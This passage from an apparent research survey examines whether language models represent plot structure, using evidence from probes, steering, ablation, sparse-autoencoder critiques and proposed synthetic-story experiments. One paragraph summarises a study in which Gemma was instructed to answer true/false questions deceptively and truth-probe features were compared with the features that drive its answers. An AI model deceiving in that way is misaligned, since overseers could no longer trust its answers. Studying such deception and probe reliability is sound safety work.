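Beyond the next event, however, the hidden states had no significant advantage over the text summaries. At the fourth event, Gemma's probe was 0.160 above the baseline but 0.022 below the better text predictor. The models may still carry information about later events, since the text summaries come from a powerful model that may extract the same information. But the results give no reason to think the hidden states contain more about those events than a good description of the story so far.

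The hidden state's advantage for the next event is more interesting, but it may have a simple explanation. The model uses the hidden state to predict the next word, and the opening words of a passage often hint at what it will be about. For example, if the next words are likely to be "The miller", a bargain or a quarrel is also likely to follow. On average, the next event starts 344 characters after the last one ends, and the text in between can lead up to it. It would be useful to compare the probe with a predictor given only the model's probabilities for the next few words. If that predictor did as well, the hidden state's advantage would be a by-product of ordinary word prediction.

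### Steering toward social events

Jung and colleagues then tested whether the probe's direction could change the stories. They added the direction for "the next event is social" to OLMo's hidden states at one layer, at every token from the end of the prompt to the end of the story. In separate conditions, they subtracted it or, as a control, added a random direction of the same size. They generated 100 stories per condition at each of six strengths.

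| Condition at the second-highest strength | Social events |
|---|---|
| No steering | 39.5% |
| Direction added | 56.6% |
| Direction subtracted | 15.1% |
| Random direction added | 32.9% |

That is a rise of 17 percentage points one way and a fall of 24 the other. At the highest strength, the changes were +26 and −33 points, but adding the direction also left seven of the 100 stories without any main event. At each of the four lower strengths, at least one of the two changes was not significant.

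The effect is large, and the random direction can't explain it. But steering throughout the story changes what kind of story the model writes, much as the instruction "write about a family feud" would, so the result doesn't show that the hidden state at the end of one event determines the type of the next. Adding the direction also lowered the share of internal events by 7 points and of world-state events by 10, so it may represent something like "this story is about how people get on".

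The same method failed in Gemma, although its probes were the most accurate of the four. Steering had no clear effect at low strengths. At the third-highest strength, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of social events, and most of the stories became incoherent. At the two highest strengths, every steered story was incoherent. Jung and colleagues had tried both Gemma and OLMo in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, and chose OLMo for the full experiment because steering had worked in it. The full experiment reused the pilot's 30 random seeds, so it isn't an independent confirmation of the pilot.

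With only two models, it's impossible to say whether Gemma uses its information about future events differently or whether the researchers chose the wrong layer or size of change.

### A lasting property or an order of events

A genre signal could produce much of this lookahead without any knowledge of plot order. Suppose half the test moments come from romances, where 60% of events are social, and half from adventures, where 15% are. A probe that recognises only the genre would rank every moment in a romance above every moment in an adventure. The romances contain 80% of the social events, so its average precision would be

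0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.555,

compared with a baseline of 0.375. That is a gain of 0.18, about the size of the gains that Jung and colleagues found, from a probe that knows nothing about which event follows which.

The measured gains mostly shrink with distance. Genre would contribute equally at every distance, so it can't explain all of the gains, and the hidden states must also contain something more local. This could be a rule about which events follow which, or it could be information about the current scene, since two characters in the middle of an argument will probably still be arguing a page later.

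These possibilities imply different results. If a lasting property explains the forecasts, a probe trained to predict the next event should also predict the third or fourth event ahead. If the forecasts instead depend on the rules for attempts and outcomes, they should change with distance, because an attempt makes an outcome likely next and a new initiating event likely after that.

OLMo's 500 stories all came from a single prompt, so they may share a few templates. When Hamilton and Mimno asked assistants for a story without saying what kind, they repeatedly got stories about lighthouse keepers. If OLMo's stories do share templates, a probe could learn when the reconciliation usually comes in them without learning anything that applies to other fiction. The text-only predictors could learn the same timing, so this affects the probe's comparison with the baseline more than its comparison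 with those predictors.

All four models were also trained as assistants. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more than next-token prediction does, because a model trained on its own writing is affected by the consequences of its earlier words. Repeating the study on the corresponding base models would show how much of the lookahead comes from next-token prediction.

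A finished story also shows only one of the futures that were possible when the model was halfway through. A rule of plot order should allow several futures, since Mara's search needs an outcome but she may or may not find the goat. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for information about such unchosen continuations in simple artificial worlds, with little success. In the main test, a probe was right about both members of a matched pair only 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. A later test used pairs of worlds that differed in which unchosen path continued, and kept the representations of the candidate paths identical. Accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. As Sion notes, failing to find such information with one method doesn't show that it is absent.

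Jung and colleagues' results clearly support only one of the four claims about story knowledge, that models carry a genre signal, and that signal also reflects what is happening in the current part of the story. They didn't test state tracking directly, since none of their probes predicted where a character was or who owned what. A model that has learned plot order should be able to forecast kinds of events. These models can, but this would be evidence of plot order only if those kinds were parts of a plot.

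The results don't show whether models track nesting, because a model that does and a model that doesn't can produce the same type of event. After the miller hands over the oars, a model that returns to the unfinished search might have Mara find her goat, while a model that lost track of the goat might have her catch a fish from the borrowed boat. Both are world-state events.

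## Removing or replacing internal components

A probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds in its hidden states, so researchers have to change those states and see what happens to the output. Steering has shifted models' ratings of emotion and genre and, in one of two models, the mix of events in their stories. These results show only that adding a direction to the hidden states can influence the output. Ablation removes something already in the model to test whether the model was relying on it.

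Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the information a probe can extract from a model with the information that affects the model's answers. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder that splits the model's hidden states into 16,384 features, they ranked the features by how closely each lines up with a truth probe from earlier work, and separately by how strongly a small change in each affects the model's preference between the two answers. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

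The researchers then removed small sets of features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answers to between 13% and 27% of the statements. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of the answers, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the features on both lists. Most of what the probe relied on therefore had little effect on the model's answers.

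### Choosing components by how they respond to stories

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026) applies this kind of test to stories. Liu, Joshi and Dawson, who wrote the survey of narrative theory and language models, worked with Andrew Piper to study three base models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so whatever these models know about stories comes from next-token prediction.

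The study scores a text's narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5. *Agency* is high if the text follows one or two central characters. *Event sequencing* is high if a reader could easily put "then" between the events. *World building* is high if a reader can imagine being there. None of these ratings measures a story grammar. If rain replaced the missing goat in Mara's story, the text would still score well on event sequencing, because the search would still come after the rain.

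The researchers had three language models rate 13,530 five-sentence passages from 18 kinds of writing, including fairy tales, memoirs, legal contracts and scientific abstracts. They kept another 394 passages, rated by human annotators, for testing.

They then ran each model on the passages and recorded the activity of three kinds of component:

- attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens
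- neurons, single units in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time
- sparse autoencoder features

For each component, they averaged the activity over a passage's tokens and calculated its rank correlation with narrativity. They chose every component with a correlation of at least 0.5.

To remove a head or a neuron, they set its output to zero. To remove a set of features, they subtracted each one's contribution from the hidden state *h*:

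*h*′ = *h* − Σⱼ *zⱼ* *dⱼ*

Here *zⱼ* is how active feature *j* is at that token and *dⱼ* is its direction. The rest of the hidden state stays the same. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen components and averaged the results over ten random sets.

### What the removal did

The first test measured how much removing components raised prediction loss on the 394 human-rated passages. The table gives the correlation between the increase for each passage and its narrativity, with the number of removed components in brackets.

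| Model | Heads | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −0.01 (2) | 0.84 (2,534) | 0.83 (695) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.13 (3) | 0.65 (3,470) | 0.86 (2,529) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 (28) | 0.65 (4,157) | 0.84 (1,211) |

For the random sets, the correlations were all between −0.06 and 0.07. So removing the chosen neurons or features hurt prediction more on stories than on contracts or abstracts, while removing random ones didn't. But the correlations measure how consistently the damage grows with narrativity, not how large it is.

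For the second test, Gemma and Llama answered 900 prompts, half asking for a story and half for an explanation of the same topics. GPT-2's text was too incoherent to use. Two other language models rated the responses. Removing the chosen features lowered Gemma's ratings by 1.86 points for agency, 1.40 for event sequencing and 1.27 for world building, while removing random sets of features lowered them by 0.36 to 0.44. In Llama, the drops were 1.53, 1.20 and 1.03, against 0.11 or less for random sets. Removing neurons had a smaller effect, and removing attention heads had hardly any.

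With the features removed, 12.7% of Gemma's outputs and 14.1% of Llama's were nearly empty or repeated themselves, roughly twice the rate for random sets of features. But excluding such outputs changed the drops by at most 0.11 points.

The third test used standard benchmarks. In story completion, a model reads four sentences of a story and has to assign a higher probability to the sensible ending than to the other one.

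| English story completion | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with nothing removed | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| Change after removing chosen features | −11.6 | −7.1 |
| Change after removing random features | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| Difference between the two changes | −9.1 | −6.4 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so both models kept most of their ability to choose the right ending. In Gemma, accuracy also fell in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, by 5.0 to 7.6 points more than with random features, although the researchers had chosen the features using English text. In Llama, the effect outside English was not significant.

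Removing the features hurt performance on elementary science questions far less than it hurt story completion. Gemma lost 0.5 points, compared with 3.1 when random features were removed, and Llama lost 0.5, compared with 0.2. The features may matter for stories and not for reasoning in general, but the difference could also come from how the two tests are scored. Story completion depends on the probability of a whole ending, while the science questions depend only on the probability of an answer letter, so anything that disrupts the prediction of narrative prose is more likely to affect story completion scores.

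A fairer comparison is with a set of questions about personal blog posts, because the models answer those with letters too. On those questions, the chosen features did 2.8 points more damage than random ones in Gemma and 1.6 points more in Llama. Both differences are significant but much smaller than those in story completion.

The researchers also tested an idea from literary theory, that a model's false claims are a kind of storytelling that fills in for missing information. If so, removing the features should make models more truthful. On questions that pit true answers against popular misconceptions, accuracy rose by 2.8 points in Gemma and 2.5 in Llama compared with random removal. Gemma did worse on a test of staying faithful to a source, and a third test showed no clear effect.

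### Agency, events and worlds

The chosen features fall into three groups, according to which of the three scales each one correlates with best. If the model handled characters and events separately, removing the event features should do most of the damage to event sequencing. It did not. Subtracting the reported drops from Llama's starting ratings gives these figures:

| What Llama wrote | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
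|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, nothing removed | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Stories without 416 agency features | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| Stories without 414 event features | 3.06 | 1.68 | 2.37 |
| Stories without 381 world features | 3.60 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Explanations, nothing removed | 1.78 | 1.49 | 1.96 |

Removing the agency features lowered event sequencing by 2.02 points, compared with 1.59 for the event features. The two groups are almost the same size, so the number of features doesn't explain the difference. Gemma shows the same pattern (1.96 against 1.55), although its agency group is nearly twice as large as its event group.

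The study takes this as a sign that the models' representation of narrative centres on agents. But without its agency features, Llama has probably just stopped telling stories, since it rates about as low as when it writes explanations (last row of the table). Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, it wrote that "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience". An explanation has few events to put in order, so it would rate low on event sequencing whether or not the agency features affect sequencing in stories.

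The event features are more interesting because the text still has a character when they are removed. In the bicycle example, a boy called John has a flat tyre, can't ride his bicycle and wants to go to the park. In story-grammar terms, the text has an initiating event and a goal but no attempt. It would be remarkable if removing these features reliably stopped Llama from moving on to the attempt, but this is one output, which the paper prints in shortened form. The ratings can't show whether this happens reliably either, because a story with no attempt and a story with muddled events would both score low.

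### Why punctuation might look like narrative

The website Neuronpedia publishes short descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which a language model writes from passages that activate them. Some descriptions of the chosen features fit the theory. One Gemma feature is described as responding to "sentences containing significant chronological or sequential events", and its highest correlation with any of the three scales is 0.71. But another, described as "punctuation and sentence endings", correlates with narrativity at 0.86. Llama has a similar punctuation feature at 0.81, and GPT-2 has one at 0.72.

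Sentence length could produce such correlations. Every passage in the dataset has five sentences. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1 at each full stop and 0 elsewhere. Its average activity would be 5/75, or 0.067, in a fairy tale of 75 tokens and 0.025 in a contract of 200 tokens, so it would be nearly three times as active in the fairy tale. Removing it would probably also hurt performance more on the fairy tale, where a larger share of the tokens come at or just after the end of a sentence. The effect on Gemma's story completion in Russian, Chinese and Hindi does not rule out this explanation, because those languages have sentence endings too.

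A punctuation feature that is active only at full stops might still hold information about what has just happened in the story. A full stop is the first point at which a model has processed the whole sentence, so it is a convenient place to store a summary. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's hidden state at the full stop. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network succeeded every time, in all seven language models they tried.

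Averaging each feature's activity over full stops, instead of over all tokens, would easily show whether it only detects full stops or summarises events. A feature that only detects full stops should be equally active at full stops in fairy tales and in contracts, while the activity of one that summarises events should differ between the two.

### Matching the activity, not just the number

The paper does not raise a more general objection, which follows from how the researchers chose the components. They picked components that were more active on stories, and the formula for removing features shows that removing a component takes away more when the component is more active. Removing the chosen set therefore takes more from the hidden states during a story than during a contract, so we should expect it to do more damage on stories, even if none of the components has anything to do with plots.

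Suppose, for the sake of argument, that every unit of removed activity raises the loss by the same amount in any text. The correlation between damage and narrativity is then the correlation between the set's total activity and narrativity. If each of *k* features has a correlation of *r* with narrativity, and the rest of their variation is independent and equally large, their total has a correlation of

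*r* √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1) *r*²)

With *r* = 0.5, just enough for the study to choose a feature, ten features together give 0.88. Real features overlap, so hundreds of them might do no better. Still, the reported 0.83 to 0.86 is about what the selection alone could produce. Testing on separate passages doesn't rule this out, because the features really are more active on stories, though what that implies remains an open question.

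The random sets don't address this problem, because they match the chosen sets only in number. GPT-2's autoencoders have about 32,000 features in each of the model's 12 layers, and exactly 32 per layer are active at any token. A random set of 695 features therefore has about 0.7 active features per token on average. Removing it changes almost nothing, and there is no reason to expect a larger change in stories. The benchmark comparison has the same problem, because the chosen features should be more active during a four-sentence story than during a science question, so removing them should do more harm to the story.

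A better control would remove as much activity from the hidden states as the target set of features does. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, describes how to build one by adding random features to the control set until the two amounts are about equal. For stories, the amounts would have to match on each kind of text separately. If they matched only on average, the target set could still remove more activity than the control set from stories and less from contracts.

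The measured effect of an intervention can depend heavily on whether the control alters the input by the same amount. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) compared a filter that removed one brain rhythm with a sham filter, using a model trained on brain-wave recordings. The real filter changed the activity of autoencoder features 7.33 times as much as the sham did. When the two filters altered the signal by the same amount, the ratio fell to 1.42. The result also depends on how one measures that amount. Dividing the original responses by the energy each filter removed gave a ratio of 0.28, meaning that the real filter had a smaller effect than the sham per unit of energy removed.

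An effect can also remain when the control features are matched. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that removing features that respond to one particular token did more damage than removing random features of similar strength at the same positions in the text. Its tests included Gemma-2-2B, so the narrative study could clearly use this kind of control.

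The strongest evidence against the objection is the kind of text the altered models wrote. Removing a lot of arbitrary activity would probably produce nonsense more often than a coherent explanation of bicycle repair. But the removed activity could be unrelated to plot without being arbitrary. If the chosen features included those for past-tense verbs and for "he" and "she", removing them might well turn a story into an explanation. An especially useful control would be to remove features like these, which have an obvious grammatical function, and are as active in stories as the chosen ones. If that did the same damage, the study would have found components that matter for how stories are worded, which is at most a genre signal.

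### How far to trust the features

The study's clearest results depend on sparse autoencoders, and by 2026 researchers had several reasons to doubt that sparse autoencoders find the units a model actually uses.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. This is a problem for anyone looking for plot categories, because a feature that responds once per episode is rare compared with one that responds to every comma.

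Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real models, including Gemma-2-2B, with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones on the usual tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions of the features predicted their activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. They should have scored much worse if the tests measured whether the features are real.

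The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting point shared only 30% of their features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for such failures, proving that an autoencoder generally can't recover all the true features unless they are extremely sparse.

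The criticism most relevant to stories comes from a study of reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) chose features in much the same way as the narrative study, by looking for those that are more active in reasoning than in other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the supposed reasoning features. The remaining features all failed a further test, in which a language model either wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrased the reasoning so that the feature was no longer active.

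Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation. An autoencoder has to describe each hidden state with few active features, so it does better to give a feature to a recurring word like "wait" than to spread reasoning, which takes many forms, over many weak features. This could also happen with stories, where "suddenly" recurs across many different kinds of attempts. The same check would be easy to run on the narrative features by inserting "one evening" and "suddenly" into a contract, and by retelling Mara's story without them.

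These doubts concern what individual features mean. The ablation result still holds, because removing a set of directions changed the models' output whether or not the directions are natural units. Removing the neurons, which are part of the original network and don't depend on an autoencoder, raised the loss on stories in the same way. The evidence that some components matter more for narrative text than for other text is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular description of what those components do.

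### Replacing a hidden state with a constructed code

Ablation is poorly suited to finding a grammar, because a grammar describes how parts fit together. Removing "Mara" from a hidden state might show that the model uses information about Mara, but not how it represents that she is paying the miller rather than the reverse. McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER that tests for this kind of structure directly. The researcher guesses how a network arranges its information, builds hidden states according to the guess, and substitutes them for the real ones. If the network behaves as before, the guess captured the structure that its behavior depends on.

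Their guess is that the network binds each word to a role. Simply adding up the words won't do. If "Mara" is (2, 1) and "miller" is (1, 3), the sum is (3, 4) whoever pays whom. Suppose instead that the payer role is (1, 0) and the payee role is (0, 1). Multiplying every number in a word by every number in its role gives a small table, and adding the tables for the two words gives

```
Mara pays the miller:      The miller pays Mara:
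  2  1                       1  2
  1  3                       3  1
```

Now the two sentences differ, and the first column always identifies the payer. In general, with fillers *fᵢ* (here the words) and roles *rᵢ*, the code is

*W*(Σᵢ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*

where ⊗ is this multiplication, and *W* and *b* stretch and shift the result to fit the network's own hidden states. DISCOVER learns the vectors for the fillers and roles, along with *W* and *b*, by trying to match the real hidden states as closely as possible.

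McCoy and colleagues first tried this on small networks trained to reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, replacing the real code with the constructed one gave at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten networks. The replacement failed badly when all letters had the same role, which shows that DISCOVER can't make just any code fit.

They then tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar, such as turning a sentence into the passive. They replaced the model's hidden states for the whole input, in all 25 layers, except those for wording that never changed. With roles suited to each task, such as "adjective of the subject", the model's average accuracy on each task stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal level.

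The code also allows precise edits. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as the object's adjective and added it as the subject's adjective. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the output changed as intended 90.3% of the time. Edits based on word order instead of sentence structure mostly failed.

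McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised each pair of word and role, such as "polite" as the subject's adjective, as a single item. They withheld certain pairs while fitting the code, then used the code on sentences containing them. In five of the six tasks, the code did clearly better than it could have if every pair were a separate item. So the network seems to combine words and roles systematically, although GPT-OSS had seen such pairs in its own training.

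The fit isn't perfect, and McCoy and colleagues think that neural networks follow rules of this kind approximately. GPT-OSS has also had post-training, so the results on the six tasks don't show what next-token prediction does alone. The experiments on full stops are more useful for that, because they included base models such as GPT-2 XL. In those experiments, a code based on a word's position in the sentence fitted complex sentences better than one based on its grammatical role.

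### Plot roles instead of sentence roles

McCoy and colleagues did not test stories, but the method would carry over. The fillers would be events and aims, and the roles would come from a story grammar. After sentence (d), when the miller hands over the oars, the code would include:

| Filler | Role |
|---|---|
| Find the goat | Goal of the outer episode |
| Get a boat | Goal of the inner episode |
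| Offer a cheese | Attempt in the inner episode |
| Receive the oars | Outcome of the inner episode |

A researcher would construct hidden states from these pairs, replace the model's own with them and compare the probabilities of several continuations, such as Mara searching the reeds or Mara going home with the oars. Rival codes would use the same fillers with different roles. One would give every event the same role, another would number the events in order, and a third would use "goal" and "attempt" without marking which episode they belong to. The numbered code is the most serious rival because position alone did so well at full stops.

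An edit could then test for nesting by swapping the roles of the two goals, so that Mara is looking for the goat in order to get a boat. The miller, for example, might have promised his boat to whoever finds the goat. Both goals are still open, and only their relation has changed. If the next sentence says that she finds the goat, the unedited story is nearly over, while the edited one should go on to the boat. The swap would not affect a model that only keeps a list of open goals.

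This would be harder than moving an adjective. The original experiments used sentences with a fixed vocabulary, whereas "search the reeds" is one of countless possible attempts. McCoy and colleagues note that their formalism can handle continuous fillers and recursive structures, but they have not yet tried either. The stories would also have to use the same event in different roles. Otherwise, the code could succeed just by encoding that a missing goat usually starts the trouble.

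Even a perfect replacement would not prove that the model uses the same code, because a rich code can contain all the information in a simpler one. A code that numbers letters from both ends works just as well for a network that counts only from the left, since the network can ignore half of each label. Similarly, a code with nested plot roles could succeed in a model that represents only the order of events. Its success would be evidence of nesting only if the simpler codes failed on the same stories.

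## An experiment that would separate a story grammar from the alternatives

To tell whether a model uses a nested code or a simpler one, researchers need stories for which the two predict different next events. Ordinary stories rarely work, because plot rules, common sense about goals and memory of similar stories usually predict the same continuation. Researchers can instead generate stories from rules they wrote themselves, as they did with the artificial languages.

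The five tests below are a proposal. Researchers have tried several parts separately, and some of their results affect the design, but nobody seems to have run the whole programme.

### Two corpora with the same events

Small models are already often trained on synthetic stories. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. Each prompt required the story to include a random noun, verb and adjective, because the stories were otherwise very repetitive. Models with a few million parameters learned to write fairly coherent stories from this data.

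The stories were still formulaic. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found "once upon a time" in 59% of them. They produced two million English stories that were more varied, each labelled with its theme, topic, style and narrative feature. The 26 narrative features include "a nested structure" and "a story within a story", but the labels aren't reliable enough for testing nesting. When a language model tried to identify the narrative feature of 200 stories, it was right only 15.5% of the time (guessing would give about 4%). Either the stories often lack the labelled feature or the model missed it.

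It would be safer for a program to draw the plot first and then fill it with events that people have written in advance. Using the letters from Mara's story, with *s* for the setting, half the stories would be plain and half would have one inner episode:

```
Plain:    s  e g a o
Nested:   s  e g  e g a o  a o
```

The program would choose the characters and places separately from the plot. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) already fills its prompts in a similar way, drawing the character (say, a curious rabbit) at random from a list. If every plot is equally likely on a farm, in a ministry and on a ship, the vocabulary reveals nothing about the plot. The corpus needs a few more precautions:

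- Every episode appears equally often as a whole story, as an outer episode and as an inner one. Getting a boat can be the whole story, and finding a goat can be what the miller demands for his boat.
- Some attempts fit several goals. Mara might cross the river to look for her goat or to visit her sister.
- Each event takes one to three sentences, and phrases such as "one evening" and "finally" are equally common in every part.

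The twin corpus uses the same events but forgets the plot. The program starts with a setting and repeatedly draws the next event from those that follow the current one in the grammar corpus, with the same probabilities. Counting "the end" as an event, the probability of a twin story is

*P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*xₙ* | *xₙ*₋₁)

On average, each event and each pair of neighbouring events then occurs as often per story as in the grammar corpus. Here is how a twin story might go after its setting:

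> One evening Mara's youngest goat did not come home. Mara wanted to find it before dark. Mara crossed the river. Mara's sister hugged her at the door.

Every step is normal, but the outcome belongs to a different goal. The number of outcomes also differs from the number of goals in half the stories in the twin corpus. In the grammar corpus, two thirds of outcomes end the story and one third lead to another attempt. The twin corpus has the same proportions, but whether an outcome ends the story doesn't depend on how many goals are open.

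In the twin corpus, an outcome still follows an attempt. A model trained on it could therefore learn the order of neighbouring plot events, but remembering which goal is open would not help it predict the next token.

The first test is to train one model on each corpus, with the same design, starting weights and amount of text. Loss should be measured at the start of each new event, because averaging over all tokens would hide the difference. Both models would then process new stories from the grammar corpus, including some that combine a familiar goal with an obstacle that never interrupted that goal in training.

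Eldan and Li's results can guide the choice of model size. With eight layers, widening the hidden state from 64 to 128 numbers raised GPT-4's rating for consistency with the start of the story from 4.45 to 7.10 out of 10, while the rating for grammar rose only from 6.14 to 7.23. Their single-layer model failed every prompt that tested whether it kept track of the context. A very small model might therefore write good sentences but still fail the plot tests for lack of capacity.

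### Probes in unfamiliar settings

The second test is to train probes for plot parts on stories from some settings and test them on stories from others. A study of moral content shows that such transfer is possible. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 200 pairs of sentences in which a mild word changes the moral meaning, such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. The pairs came in four types, which shared almost none of these words. Probes trained on three types and tested on the fourth averaged 84.8% accuracy on OLMo-2 1B, compared with 59.8% for a classifier based on word counts.

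The probe might be trained on stories set on farms and in ministries, then tested on finding the attempts in stories set aboard a ship. The language model's training stories should omit one setting altogether, with that setting's vocabulary appearing only in lists and descriptions. A model that completes remembered examples would then have no remembered story with that setting to use.

The test stories should also include sentences, such as "She crossed the river", that are worded identically but play different roles in different stories. A separate probe would try to decode the number of open goals. The experiment would still need the usual controls, because Finke and colleagues' probes for story labels reached about 40% relative accuracy, well above chance, even on networks with random weights.

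### Swapping the plot stage

The third test checks whether the model uses what the probe finds. In one story, Mara has just searched the reeds, so an outcome should come next. In the other, the man with the expiring visa has just decided to stay until spring, so an attempt should come next.

The researchers average the hidden states for each of the five parts over many settings. The differences between these averages define at most four directions. Let *P* be the projection onto those directions, which keeps only the plot-stage component of a hidden state. The edited state for Mara's story is then

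*h*′ = *h*_Mara − *P* *h*_Mara + *P* *h*_visa

This replaces Mara's plot stage with the man's and changes nothing else. If the model uses the component as a plot grammar would, Mara should now try again to find her goat rather than start queuing at a ministry.

To measure this, the researchers would compare the total probability of several prewritten outcomes with the total for several prewritten attempts, all about Mara. They would also check that sentences about visas don't become more likely. They should make the swap at every token of the latest event, because later layers could otherwise recover the original stage from nearby tokens.

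Swapping between two stories at the same stage should change very little, and so should a swap of the same size along random directions. Swapping the setting component should change the characters and places but not the kind of event, the opposite of the main edit. This test is simpler than replacing whole hidden states with codes of fillers and roles, as in DISCOVER, because it requires only the average state for each part.

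### Interrupting the search

The fourth test uses the nested version of Mara's story, up to the point where the miller hands over the oars. Three changes to the story would help show what brings her back to the search.

The first is the version in which Mara wants the boat so she can visit her sister rather than to find the goat. Both versions should mention the goat and the sister, so that only Mara's goal differs.

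A model that only keeps a list of open goals could still pass, so in the second change the goat wanders up to her while she is bargaining for the boat. A model that has connected the two goals should have her stop bargaining, because she no longer needs the boat. If she also wanted the boat for a fishing trip, she should carry on. The grammar corpus contains no such stories, so this variation suits models trained on ordinary text.

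The third change adds another level, in which Mara first has to get the miller's cat off the roof. Stories in the grammar corpus have at most two levels, so a model that has only stored the corpus's two patterns should predict that the story ends after the second outcome, before Mara has looked for the goat.

### Open models and their checkpoints

The fifth test repeats the probes, swaps and interruptions on open models to find out what networks learn from ordinary text, because artificial corpora can only show what they are able to learn. OLMo 3 is a good choice because its training data is public and researchers can download checkpoints from many points in training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 checkpoints from the first stage alone, from the untrained network at step 0 to step 1,413,814.

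The last checkpoint of the first training stage is a better base model for this purpose than the finished OLMo 3 Base. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the first stage uses a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other natural text. Midtraining then adds 100 billion tokens that include question answering and instruction following. The finished base model has therefore already been trained on some of an assistant's tasks.

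Comparing a base model with its post-trained versions requires giving them all the same prompt. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of OLMo 32B continue human stories and measured how unevenly the topic moved from sentence to sentence. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's continuations were 8% less uneven than the human ones, and after supervised fine-tuning the gap was 15%. But the base model received only the beginning of the story, while the others also received an instruction in a chat format, so the difference between the base and fine-tuned models combines the effects of training and prompt, as Li and colleagues point out.

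A base model's wrong answer about which part of the plot comes next also wouldn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models could judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training. When the question was whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average. The proposed tests therefore use the probabilities the model assigns to fixed continuations.

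Laubrock's models included a version of OLMo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning from the base model, without first imitating example answers. Testing it would help show which kind of post-training changes the results. Probes trained on the base model may well work on the post-trained versions, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that post-training changed the direction for truth very little.

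The checkpoints would show when each ability appears. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for contextual moral meaning transferred between sentence types with 55% accuracy, close to chance, in the untrained OLMo-2 1B. Their accuracy levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that early checkpoints mostly had features for suffixes and irregular plurals, and later ones had more features for abstract grammatical functions.

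A property can appear late without reflecting abstract knowledge. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the order in which four properties became readable exactly matched how well simple word counts could detect them. If nesting appeared after genre, the nesting probe might just have had fewer helpful words.

### Removing stories from the training data

Checkpoints can't show which texts taught the model about plots. To find out, researchers have to change the data and train again. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT on two billion words each. One used only Wikipedia, and the other used three-quarters Wikipedia and one-quarter novels.

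| Share of hidden words guessed correctly | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| In new Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| In new novels | 54% | 66% |

On the novels, the second model's loss was about 1.03 bits per word lower, but much of the benefit could come from dialogue and style. Even on Wikipedia, the model trained on novels was better at predicting words such as "she", "could" and "want". By Roland and So's reading, nearly all the passages from novels where it improved most involved several characters at a turning point, which is some evidence that it learned about plot. But the passages were only 100 words long, and BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap, so the study provides little evidence about whether next-token prediction teaches plots.

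A better design would train small next-token models under four conditions:

1. ordinary mixed text
2. the same mix with narrative passages replaced by other text from the same sources
3. the same mix with every story cut into paragraphs, which are scattered among other documents
4. the same mix without stories about looking for something lost

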